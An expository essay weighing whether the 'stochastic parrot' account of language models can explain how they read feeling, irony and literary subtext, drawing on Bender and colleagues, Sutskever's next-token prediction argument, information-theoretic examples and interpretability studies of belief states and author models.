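# Can the stochastic-parrot view explain how language models handle emotion and literature?

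## What the stochastic-parrot claim says about feeling and literature

The term "stochastic parrot" describes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as systems that join words together by probability without understanding them. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which was mainly about the drawbacks of building ever larger models: the energy they use, the mass of unexamined text they learn from, and the research effort they draw away from other work. The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year in 2023 (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*), and people now use it for the general view that language models reproduce human language without understanding it. Meanwhile, models have become good at naming unstated feelings, catching irony,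 and commenting on stories that no critic has written about. People disagree about whether the parrot view can explain these abilities.

In an invented example, someone types to a chatbot, "The piano tuner came this morning. I'd forgotten to cancel him. He said Mum had kept it beautifully." None of these sentences mentions a death, but together they suggest that the writer's mother has died. A reply with advice on how often to tune a piano would miss this, while one that began "I'm sorry, that must have been hard to hear" would recognise it. The disagreement is about what explains the second reply.

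The model could produce the same words in either of two ways. It may have learned that condolences tend to follow when people write about a parent in the past tense and mention unfinished household business. Or its calculations may contain something like a description of the situation (the mother has died, her child is dealing with the house, and the appointment was made before her death), and the reply depends on that description.

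### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bender and colleagues define a language model by its training task: the system learns to predict how likely a token is, given the text before it or around it. In chatbots it is the text before. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes

p(next token | all the tokens so far)

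and training pushes up the probability of whichever token in fact came next. The usual penalty is −log p. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. After each batch of text the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. This is next-token prediction. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Bender and colleagues had most in view, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes of text.

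To write, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. "Stochastic" refers to that random draw. In the October 2024 interview with Costello and the other editors, Bender explains that the word means random but in line with a probability distribution, so the system parrots without repeating anything verbatim. Bender adds that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat back without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind.

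Older language models, called n-gram models, predicted each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer. Such a model could not have connected "piano tuner" with "Mum" in the message above, because ten words lie between them. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, can process far longer stretches of text. Bender and colleagues grant that its output seems coherent over whole paragraphs, but they stress that this coherence is only apparent.

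A language model first learns to predict a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. At this point it continues whatever document it is given, so it might well respond to the piano message by adding a fourth sentence to it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, and they also have people compare its answers and shift it towards the ones they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Bender (2024), in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, contrasts the result with older chatbots, whose builders listed in advance what users might want and matched each want to an action. The newer kind can reply to anything with engaging, on-topic text.

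### Affect, pragmatics and subtext

"Emotion and literature" covers several abilities, and a model could have one without the others.

Affect is the emotion and mood that a text expresses, implies or evokes. *Bleak House* (1853) opens with mud and fog, and the fog conveys the misery of the Court of Chancery well before any character has suffered from it. A reader who calls the opening oppressive is reporting affect.

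Pragmatics is how hearers get from what a speaker says to what the speaker means. At the start of *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), Jane Austen's narrator calls it a universally acknowledged truth that a rich single man must want a wife. Readers infer that his neighbours, who have daughters, want him to want a wife. Irony, hints and understatement all work this way, and someone who knew only the dictionary and the grammar would misunderstand them.

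Subtext is what a story conveys about its characters without stating it. In the last act of Chekhov's *The Cherry Orchard* (1904), everyone expects Lopakhin to propose to Varya. When the two are left alone, she looks for something among the luggage, he remarks on the frost, and she answers that the thermometer is broken. Then someone calls him from outside and he hurries off without proposing. Neither of them mentions the proposal or how much its absence hurts Varya. The mother's death in the piano message is also subtext, on a smaller scale.

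### The passage from 2021

Bender and colleagues' sample of machine text is a set of answers GPT-3 gave about a Russian mercenary group, including a confidently worded career history of its commander. They did not write about grief or Chekhov, but their theory is about implicit meaning, so it applies to subtext at least as directly as it does to those answers.

On their account, human language use takes place between people who share common ground and know that they share it. The speaker has a communicative intent, meaning something to get across or bring about by speaking, and each party models the other's mental state as they go along. Readers do this even with an author they have never met: they build a partial picture of who is writing and interpret the words by it. (This is a good description of what happens in a theatre. An audience hears the remark about the thermometer as a failed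 proposal partly because it assumes that Chekhov put the remark there for a reason.)

Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text is not "grounded in communicative intent", in "any model of the world", or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They say it could not have been, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine cannot share any. If one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, they conclude, the meaning that the other side finds is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". They therefore describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", using information about which forms go together but "without any reference to meaning".

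According to the stochastic-parrot claim, nobody is trying to console anyone in the case of the piano message, and nothing in the machine corresponds to the dead mother, the forgotten appointment, or the state of the person typing. On this view, that person feels consoled because people hear sentences of that form as consolation.

### Three claims

These denials don't stand or fall together, and a good deal of the argument since 2021 has come from treating them as one. By one count from 2026, at least seven different claims go under the phrase, running from the idea that models are simple chains of word-to-word probabilities to the idea that real reasoning needs consciousness. For emotion and literature, three matter most:

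- The surface claim: regularities among word forms explain a model's output, and no model of the situation or of the people in it plays a part.
- The intent claim: nothing a model writes expresses a communicative intent or connects to anything outside language.
- The reader claim: the people who read a model's output supply the meaning they find in it.

Observation could refute the surface claim, because it is a claim about mechanism. Researchers can change a single detail of the piano message, so that the tuner says Mum *keeps* it beautifully and asks when she'll be back from the shops, and see whether the condolences disappear. They can repeat this hundreds of times, with situations unlike anything in the training text. They can also look inside the model for an internal state that accompanies bereavement however it is worded, and see whether altering that state changes the reply. None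 of these tests is decisive alone, but together they could make the claim very hard to hold. Defenders of the claim should be held to its second half, that the model builds no picture of the situation. Without it, "it's only regularities" rules out nothing, since any computation over text exploits regularities in some sense, including one that builds a detailed picture of a bereaved household.

The intent claim is harder to test. Its last part, about a connection to things outside language, can be tested, at least once models take in something besides text. The part about intent depends on what counts as having an intent. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues consider language models whose output a larger system steers towards a certain style or topic, and they deny that this amounts to communicative intent. Their test is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, "has accountability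 for the truth of the utterances produced". This criterion is social, so no measurement of the model can show whether it has been met. If a court held a company answerable for its chatbot's statements, that would go some way towards meeting the criterion, even if the model stayed the same.

The reader claim is plainly true in one respect and doubtful in another. People do read minds into text on thin evidence, and experiments can measure how readily they do it. But if a stranger who sees only the reply to the piano message can work out that somebody's mother has died, that information came from the reply. The stranger needed English to understand it, but so does anyone who reads a letter of condolence from an aunt. The aunt's letter differs from the machine's reply in that the aunt meant it, which is the intent claim again. Bender and colleagues put their conclusion as a conditional, that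 if one side has no meaning, the other side's comprehension is an illusion. The reader claim in its full strength therefore depends on the intent claim. Without the intent claim, it makes the more modest and probably correct point that readers supply the sense of being addressed by somebody.

The surface claim can be false while the intent claim is true. A weather program contains a detailed model of tomorrow's storm but doesn't intend to communicate anything. A language model might likewise track the grief in a conversation closely and choose its words accordingly, yet mean nothing by them. Evidence that a model follows the subtext of a story therefore doesn't show whether it means anything by its words.

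### Representing an emotion and having one

Whether the model feels anything is a separate question from all three. A model represents sadness if it has an internal state that correlates with somebody's sadness, carries information about it, and helps produce the output. To have the emotion, the model itself would have to be sad. A psychiatrist's notes represent a patient's despair, but notes can't feel despair. An actor can represent Varya's disappointment every night for a year and still be cheerful after each performance.

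So evidence that a language model represents feelings is not evidence that it has them. The reverse mistake, concluding that a model has no representation of feeling because it feels nothing, is just as easy to make and more common among people who like the parrot phrase. A model could represent feelings without having any. Public arguments often confuse the two claims, as they did over the biologist Richard Dawkins's exchange with Claude, Anthropic's model.

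Bender, too, has sometimes merged the question of what the text rests on with the question of whether the model has an inner life. In the 2024 interview, Bender says that people who hear "stochastic parrot" as an insult take it to mean that the model "has no inner life, which is true", and adds that this is what the phrase means. The 2021 passage makes no claim about inner life and concerns only what the text rests on. A reader could accept all of it and remain undecided about whether the model has an inner life, or reject most of it and still be sure that the model has none.

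### What Bender and Mitchell have said since

In May 2026, in a set of "frequently unasked questions" about the phrase "stochastic parrot", Bender wrote that it describes how language models work and is not an empirical hypothesis. Bender made the same point in the 2024 interview, calling the phrase "just a description" when people apply it to a model, but a dehumanising one when they apply it to each other.

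The stochastic-parrot claim is partly fair. A pretrained language model does learn by predicting tokens and does write by sampling them at random, however well it scores on a test of irony. If "stochastic parrot" meant only this, nobody would need to dispute it, but we also couldn't use it to determine whether the model had followed a story.

In 2021, though, Bender and colleagues made a larger claim. They denied that a language model's text rests on a model of the world or of the reader's mind, and whether a program contains such a model is a factual question that people can investigate. Models that did well on tests of understanding, they wrote, were exploiting accidental cues and not understanding language, and one could show this by carefully editing the tests to remove those cues. That was a respectable empirical argument for the systems of the time. Anyone who accepts it also has to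 count results of the same kind as evidence when they favor understanding.

One way to keep the denials beyond the reach of experiment is to rely on the word "grounded". The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who goes through the passage sentence by sentence, does roughly this. Salvaggio accepts that a language model has a model of *its own* world, a closed one made of the ways people talk, but says it has no reference to the state of the actual world. If it is connected to a live railway timetable, it will say correctly whether the train has left, but Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, because the model receives the information about the train as more text.

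This position is coherent, but it gives up the surface claim, or comes close to it. If a model can form a detailed inner picture of how bereaved people talk, think and behave entirely from what people have written, then it may have what it needs to read the piano message correctly. The remaining dispute is over whether that picture is about anything. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller had argued for a stricter view, using a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable. The 2021 paper takes from that work the premise that a language pairs forms with meanings and that the training data contain only the forms.

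Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's four authors, limited the phrase differently in a March 2026 post arguing that AI is not a stochastic parrot. Mitchell applies it to language models but not to the larger "AI systems" that companies build around them. Mitchell describes the mechanism much as Bender does. In this account, the model learns by following text piece by piece, and it writes by parroting short spans according to how probable they are as continuations. Mitchell also wants the phrase to stop people from assuming that the machinery is humanlike just because the output feels humanlike. That is good advice, and it also applies in reverse, since a low opinion of the machinery doesn't establish what the output can do.

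Bender would avoid the term "AI" in making Mitchell's point. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it groups language models with protein-structure predictors, chess programs and face matchers. Still, Bender and Mitchell would both reject the sentence "AI is a stochastic parrot", which is how most people have met the idea.

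### What post-training and images change

The paper appeared in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. In the 2024 interview, Bender recalls that the authors thought they were on thin ice with the parrot section, because hardly anyone was then using language models to generate text for people to read. The models were mostly used inside other systems, for example to help a transcription program choose between similar-sounding words. The chatbots that people now show their stories to have gone through a further stage of training, which the passage doesn't cover.

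Post-training weakens one premise of the stochastic-parrot claim, that training never involved a listener. In RLHF, people read the model's answers and say which they prefer, and the model changes in response. Salvaggio finds the denial of any model of the reader's mind the hardest part of the passage to accept, because a whole industry has been calibrating these systems to an imagined reader. Salvaggio still thinks the intent belongs to the company and not to the model. Much of the ordinary training text is people sharing thoughts with a listener, but Salvaggio thinks even this text preserves only the linguistic trace of what they wanted.

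Post-training that rewards replies people find perceptive can make a model more perceptive, since tracking the user's state is one way to earn the reward. It can also teach the model whatever merely *sounds* perceptive to raters, such as a warm, slightly grave tone that suits many messages, whether or not they concern a death. That second possibility makes the reader claim more plausible for a modern assistant than it was for GPT-3, because training has now adjusted the text to the habits of interpretation that Bender and colleagues warned about. The tone of a reply is therefore poor evidence that the model is tracking the user's state. The relevant evidence is whether the reply's content changes when the situation does.

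Many current models learn from pictures as well as text, and can connect the word "piano" to photographs of pianos. This affects a different premise, that the training data are only form. Bender has conceded that a model linking images and text may meet a very thin definition of understanding. In the 2024 interview, Bender allowed only for "whatever mapping between text and image is truly in the model", and warned that people will always believe there is more to it than there is, because they do so much of the sense-making themselves.

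Even a thin link refutes the broadest form of the intent claim, which holds that nothing a model writes connects to anything outside language. It is less clear how much such a link helps a model interpret Varya. A picture can show a woman searching through luggage, and perhaps her tears, but neither a photograph nor the line about the thermometer shows what she had been hoping for. To get that right, a model has to infer it from what people in such situations tend to want, which it will have learned mostly from text.

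## The argument that predicting human text requires modelling feeling and intent

In pretraining, developers reward a language model only for predicting tokens. They don't teach it what somebody in Varya's position would be hoping for. The best-known argument that this training is enough comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The day after the release, in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, he described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the murderer, but the text stops just before the name. "Predict that word," Sutskever says in Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He argued that a system that keeps getting better at predicting such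 words must be understanding the book better and better.

As numbered premises, the argument is:

1. Pretraining pushes a model towards giving high probability to whatever token in fact comes next.
2. Some of those tokens depend on facts that the text hasn't stated, as the name on the last page depends on who committed the murder.
3. To predict such tokens well, a model has to work out the unstated facts from the text so far.
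4. Working out unstated facts from a text is a large part of what people mean by understanding it.
5. So the better a model predicts, the more it understands.

If this is right, the surface claim is false of any sufficiently good predictor. Sutskever was more guarded five months earlier in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast episode that uses the same example. Sutskever called the argument "intuitive", but described understanding as "a bit of a nebulous concept" and pointed out that prediction is easy to measure. Sutskever also said that a very good system might only narrow the suspects down to two or three.

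The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the detective novel is a difficult case for it. A reader who hasn't followed the alibis can still guess the murderer fairly often by picking the least suspicious character. A model trained on reviews that reveal the murderer in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* doesn't need the clues. The murderer's name is also only one word among tens of thousands, so a model could get it wrong in every novel and still have excellent average accuracy.

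### The training task and what it produces

Many people reject the argument before they get to premise 3, because they think a system trained to predict tokens is only predicting tokens, whatever it looks like from outside. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that they confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but somebody doing long division isn't thinking about either. According to predictive coding, an influential theory, much of the brain's learning consists of predicting the next sensation and correcting the error, yet nobody concludes that people merely predict sensations.

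Alexander cites a study of Claude's internal workings that examines how it predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curve. Although the task was literally next-token prediction, it did not specify this method.

This is a good answer to "it only predicts tokens", but it doesn't show what a model has learned about people. Alexander expects that the inside of a model, described abstractly, "probably looks like a world-model". However, the curve could equally well be one of many odd tricks, each useful for one task.

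AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, another restatement from 2026, allows for this. Its example is a doctor's case notes, in which a bat farmer comes in with a cough and then develops a fever. The doctor only has to write down what happened, whereas a model that predicts the notes has to anticipate it. A weaker model can predict "fever" because the word often occurs with "cough", but to keep getting more accurate, a model eventually has to build something like a theory of the disease. Novelists have a similar advantage over anyone predicting their novels, since they can decide what a character feels and write accordingly.

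### From the murderer to the mourner

Sutskever applied the same reasoning to feelings in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also in March 2023. He said that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas create their behaviour, and that all of those "could be deduced from next-token prediction". In the conversation with Huang, he called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network trained on it learns about people's "hopes, dreams and motivations".

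What people say next depends on how they feel, so a good predictor of their words must keep track of their feelings. Suppose the person who typed the message about the piano tuner keeps typing. If their mother has died, the next sentence may be about the empty house, or about who will take the piano. If she has only moved to a smaller flat, it may be about whether the tuner charged for the visit. A model that has inferred which of these happened will predict the next words better.

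OpenAI had some evidence for this well before GPT-3. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a small network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, one character at a time, without star ratings. Andreas (2022) recounts in *Language Models as Agent Models* that one of the network's 4,096 units came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value agreed with positive or negative ratings 92% of the time. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at one extreme or the other, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, explains that such a unit would appear because recognising that a review is angry helps in predicting its next character.

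The unit was a crude forerunner of emotion vectors, the directions in a larger model's internal activity that each correspond to one emotion concept. It is modest evidence, since product reviewers usually say outright whether they like the product. But the network learned to track approval without being explicitly trained to, because doing so helped it predict text.

### What ignoring a feeling costs

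We can calculate how much it helps. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's average penalty, or log loss, is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the text and D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] is the model's divergence from the true distribution. Entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, and no predictor can remove it. The divergence is the extra cost of having the probabilities wrong. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q matches p exactly, so all the pressure that training exerts comes from the divergence. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs exactly 1 bit.

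A character's grief is a latent state: it shapes the text without being written in it. A predictor that ignores a latent state S can at best give each token its average probability over the possible states. It then pays a surcharge of

I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S)

which is the information that the state carries about the next token X.

Suppose a character in a story is equally likely to be grieving or relieved, and the earlier pages make clear which. The next word is either "wept" or "laughed", and the probability of "wept" is 0.8 if she is grieving and 0.2 if she is relieved. A predictor that ignores her state can do no better than assign 0.5 to each word, which gives an average loss of 1 bit. A predictor that uses her state can lower the average loss to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.722 bits. Tracking her feelings therefore reduces the average loss at this word by 0.278 bits.

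A predictor could also rely on a surface cue, a word or pattern that correlates with the right answer, without following the situation. Suppose a mention of a funeral goes with grief, and its absence with relief, 90% of the time. When the text mentions a funeral, the right probability for "wept" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

| What the predictor uses | Probability it gives to "wept" | Average cost in bits |
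|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her state | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| The surface cue | 0.74 or 0.26 | 0.827 |
| Her actual state | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.722 |

A predictor can capture 0.173 of the 0.278 bits, a little over 60%, from the cue alone, without understanding what has happened to her. Only the remaining 0.105 bits push it to go beyond the cue.

Most of that pressure comes from cases where the cue misleads, which are often the cases writers care about. In Kate Chopin's "The Story of an Hour" (1894), Louise Mallard weeps at the news that her husband has died in a railway accident, then goes up to her room and finds that she is glad to be free. When he walks in alive, she drops dead, and the doctors attribute her death to joy. A predictor that had only the cue would give the same explanation and miss her gladness at being free.

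Modelling feeling also improves prediction on only a few tokens, since most tokens in a story would be the same whatever the character felt. If the gain is 0.105 bits on one token in a thousand, it averages about 0.0001 bits per token, and a model has many larger gains to make first. But a mood usually affects more than one word, and a predictor that never picks up on it predicts each of those words less well. These figures show why a model might go beyond the cue late in training, or only for the feelings that people write about most, but not whether a particular model has done so.

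### Belief states

A real predictor doesn't receive the character's state as an input and has to infer it. The correct prediction is an average over the possible states, weighted by how probable each one is given the text so far:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(state | text) × p(next token | state, text)

The set of weights p(state | text) is called a belief state. If a reader thinks grief and relief equally likely and then learns that the character wept, the probabilities above raise the chance of grief from 0.5 to 0.8. If she weeps on a second, independent occasion, it rises to 0.94.

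This equation fixes only what comes out of an ideal predictor. It doesn't require that anything inside the predictor correspond to the weights. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for them. They began from the dispute over whether transformers are stochastic parrots or build world models, and they called Sutskever's view natural "but not formal". To make it formal they used hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. For such a machine one can compute exactly what an ideal observer should believe after any sequence of tokens. After each new token x, the observer's belief b changes by the rule

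new b(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) × p(x, s′ | s)

where s is the hidden state before the step and s′ the state after it.

In one experiment the machine had three hidden states and emitted three different tokens. The ideal observer's beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the tokens without showing it the hidden states, then fitted a linear map from its internal activity to the ideal beliefs. The mapped activity formed the same fractal. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences to break any link between the activity and the beliefs.

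Another experiment bears more directly on whether a model trained to predict the next token learns only what it needs for that prediction. The machine emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. The first bit is therefore no help in predicting the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the transformer kept this kind of information before it was needed. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

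Fiction often delays revealing what a character feels. A character may say "I'm fine" whether or not it's true, and the truth may come out three chapters later. A predictor that didn't keep track of whether the character meant it would predict that later passage less accurately.

These transformers were tiny and their world had at most five hidden states. Shai and colleagues noted that a model of natural language would have to compress its beliefs, and they hadn't tested whether the transformer used the beliefs it represented. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses both points. The researchers gave six ordinary open models strings of letters, each 20,000 tokens long, from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed for the study. Linear maps recovered the ideal beliefs with peak R² values from 0.83 to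 0.99. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers overwrote the relevant part of the models' activity to match the right belief, but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated belief. So the models do use these states, at least for strings of letters.

Jerpelea (2026) studied a case closer to mood in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary-looking text while steering it by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, moving between neighbours on a ring of eight. Jerpelea likens this hidden variable to an emotion that drifts through a story. A small transformer then learned from the text alone. A linear map from the small transformer's internal activity could identify the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal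 observer with full access to the steered model.

The planted variable supplied only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, or roughly 0.07 to 0.14 bits. The 0.105 bits left over in the example of the weeping character fall within that range, so a pressure of this size can be enough for a model to learn from. The comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because Jerpelea's variable acted on every token and a character's grief doesn't. Much of the transformer's success also came from recognising each direction by its effects on the text. A second transformer, trained on text where the directions came in no particular order, still reached 52% on the same documents.

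Looking for belief states in a large model is harder when nobody knows the true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a similar shape can arise when several internal features each respond to different contexts, without weighing one possibility against another.

### Models of authors

The hidden states in these experiments belonged to machines or to a steered model. In ordinary text they belong to people, who write because they believe some things and want others. Andreas models this as a chain: a person has beliefs and desires, forms a communicative intention that fits them, and puts it into words. Only the words reach the training data. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer parts of the rest of the chain, in an approximate way, and that what they infer then shapes what they write. (The chain is a simplification, and Andreas names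 emotion in a footnote as one of the things it leaves out.)

To show how this could happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they conflict. Each article has a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state five tokens into an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time.

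The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, as the internet is, but each article is mostly coherent, and working out who is writing improves prediction. A model trained on millions of people who disagree may therefore have learned a great many coherent points of view, and be able to identify which one a text expresses. This answers critics of language models, who often argue that such a model can't have learned any.

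Andreas found signs of the same thing in the real models of the time. On questions that tempt people into popular errors, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time by default, 58% when the prompt presented the answers as the work of a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The two prompts contained none of the answers and changed only what sort of person seemed to be speaking.

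Andreas also shows how this goes wrong. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", a 2022 version of GPT-3 wrote that it was her favourite food, that she always made it when the writer was a child, and that after her death the writer couldn't bring themselves to eat it. The tone suits a bereavement, but the continuation contradicts the prompt, which implies that the writer ate grilled cheese only after she died. The model followed a surface cue without following the situation.

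Andreas denies that a model as a whole is an agent with a communicative intent, even where it infers what an author wants. The encyclopedia network had no view about which statements were true, although it could produce text like that of somebody who did. This evidence is therefore compatible with the intent claim but harder to reconcile with the surface claim, because researchers could measure the network's representation of the author, and changing that representation changed its output.

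### A proof about entailment

Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a model can't, even in principle, learn meaning from form alone, because they tied meaning to speakers' intent. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) replied in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* with a proof about one part of meaning, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat". They proved that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knows exactly how probable each text is can work out which sentences entail which.

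They started with an unrealistically simple speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences that they believe. Somebody who has just said that John has at least two cats may say so again, and is exactly as likely to say that he has a cat, because they must believe that too. They are less likely, on average, to add that he has at least three, because only some of the people who believe in two cats believe in three. So x entails y exactly when

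p(xy) = p(xx)

where xy means x followed by y.

People don't talk like that, so Merrill and colleagues turned to speakers who follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice. Such a speaker weighs what a sentence would tell the hearer against the cost of saying it, and gains nothing by repeating what the hearer already knows. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

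where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding y with stopping there. The two sides are equal when saying y after x is as uninformative as saying y twice.

The assumptions are strong. Speakers must say only what they believe (though they may be mistaken), hearers must absorb everything, and the language model must have every probability exactly right. Merrill and colleagues also estimated how much text would be needed to run the test by counting sentences. Four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much.

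Two years later Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from others, well above chance on the broad datasets, and on those datasets models that predicted text better tended to do better on the test. But the models usually gave entailed sentences higher scores than the rest, which is the opposite of what should happen in theory, since speakers should avoid an entailed sentence because it adds nothing.

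The mistake seems to lie in the theory of speakers. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles, and found that at least about one sentence in a thousand followed entirely from the five before it. By their conservative estimate, a speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce at most one such sentence in 100,000. People repeat themselves to explain, among other reasons. The models had learned this pattern from the text, but the theorists had assumed that speakers avoid repetition.

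The proof refutes the claim that a model trained only on text cannot in principle learn meaning, for anyone who counts entailment as part of meaning. It is less useful for explaining subtext. "He said Mum had kept it beautifully" doesn't entail that she is dead, and readers infer that she is by asking why somebody would put it that way. Irony violates the proof's assumptions, since Austen's narrator doesn't believe the "truth universally acknowledged" that opens *Pride and Prejudice*. The general idea applies to these cases better than the theorem does. People's aims shape what they choose to say, so a model that learns the patterns in what they say has learned something about their aims.

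### Good prediction without the right model

Sutskever's argument applies only to feelings that affect what people write, because predicting text can't reveal any others. A perfunctory letter of condolence and a heartfelt one may use the same words, and predicting those words would not require a model to distinguish the two. In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever replied that text contains more information than one would think. He said that models trained only on text could answer that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about colour slowly enters what people write. Information about feelings probably enters text faster. The limit also matters less for fiction, where a character has no private grief beyond what the text can support.

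The argument also covers only pretraining. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes Sutskever describing the later stage as the one "where we communicate to the neural network what we want".

The most serious difficulty is that a model can predict its data almost perfectly without correctly modelling what produces it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were nearly flawless, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law of gravitation. Its force predictions were poor, and when Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples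 of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The models mostly chose legal moves, but on new tasks they tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves correct. A model that processed fiction this way might not distinguish guilt from grief in a scene where either would make a character leave the table.

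This result is compatible with that of Shai and colleagues, whose transformer kept distinctions that the next token didn't need, because the two groups measured different things. Shai and colleagues tested what information a linear map could find inside the model, while Vafa and colleagues tested what the model relied on when it had to learn something new from a few examples. A model can contain information without using it. For the piano message, the model has to use the information, because the situation will be new in its details.

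In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the planetary result. They traced much of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the model started with no information about which bins were neighbours. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their transformer continuous coordinates and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent Newton's forces.

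So learning by prediction doesn't rule out finding the underlying law, but good predictions don't guarantee it either. Given a long stretch of the past, as language models are, the transformer learned Kepler's ellipses. Planets do move very nearly in ellipses, so this is more than a surface cue, and anyone who knows it can predict where a planet will be next year. But it isn't enough to work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. A language model might similarly have learned the usual course of a bereavement and predict most of what mourners write. It would still misread Louise Mallard unless it had also inferred what her marriage was like.

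## The argument that prediction is not understanding

Some linguists and philosophers think a system could predict text extremely well and still understand none of it. Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), arguing that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, however much text it has.

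### Form, meaning and intent

For Bender and Koller, form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form to something that isn't language. They define it as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M is therefore a collection of pairs (e, i), each of which matches an expression with something a speaker can use it to get across. To understand an expression is to recover i from e.

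Listeners do this using conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same across all its uses. Another relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s. The speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener works out s from the words, then infers i from s, the situation and some guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

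In the piano message, the conventional meaning (s) of "He said Mum had kept it beautifully" is that some man reported that the writer's mother had looked after something well. The writer's intent (i) may be to let a friend know that the remark hurt. Inferring i from s requires pragmatics.

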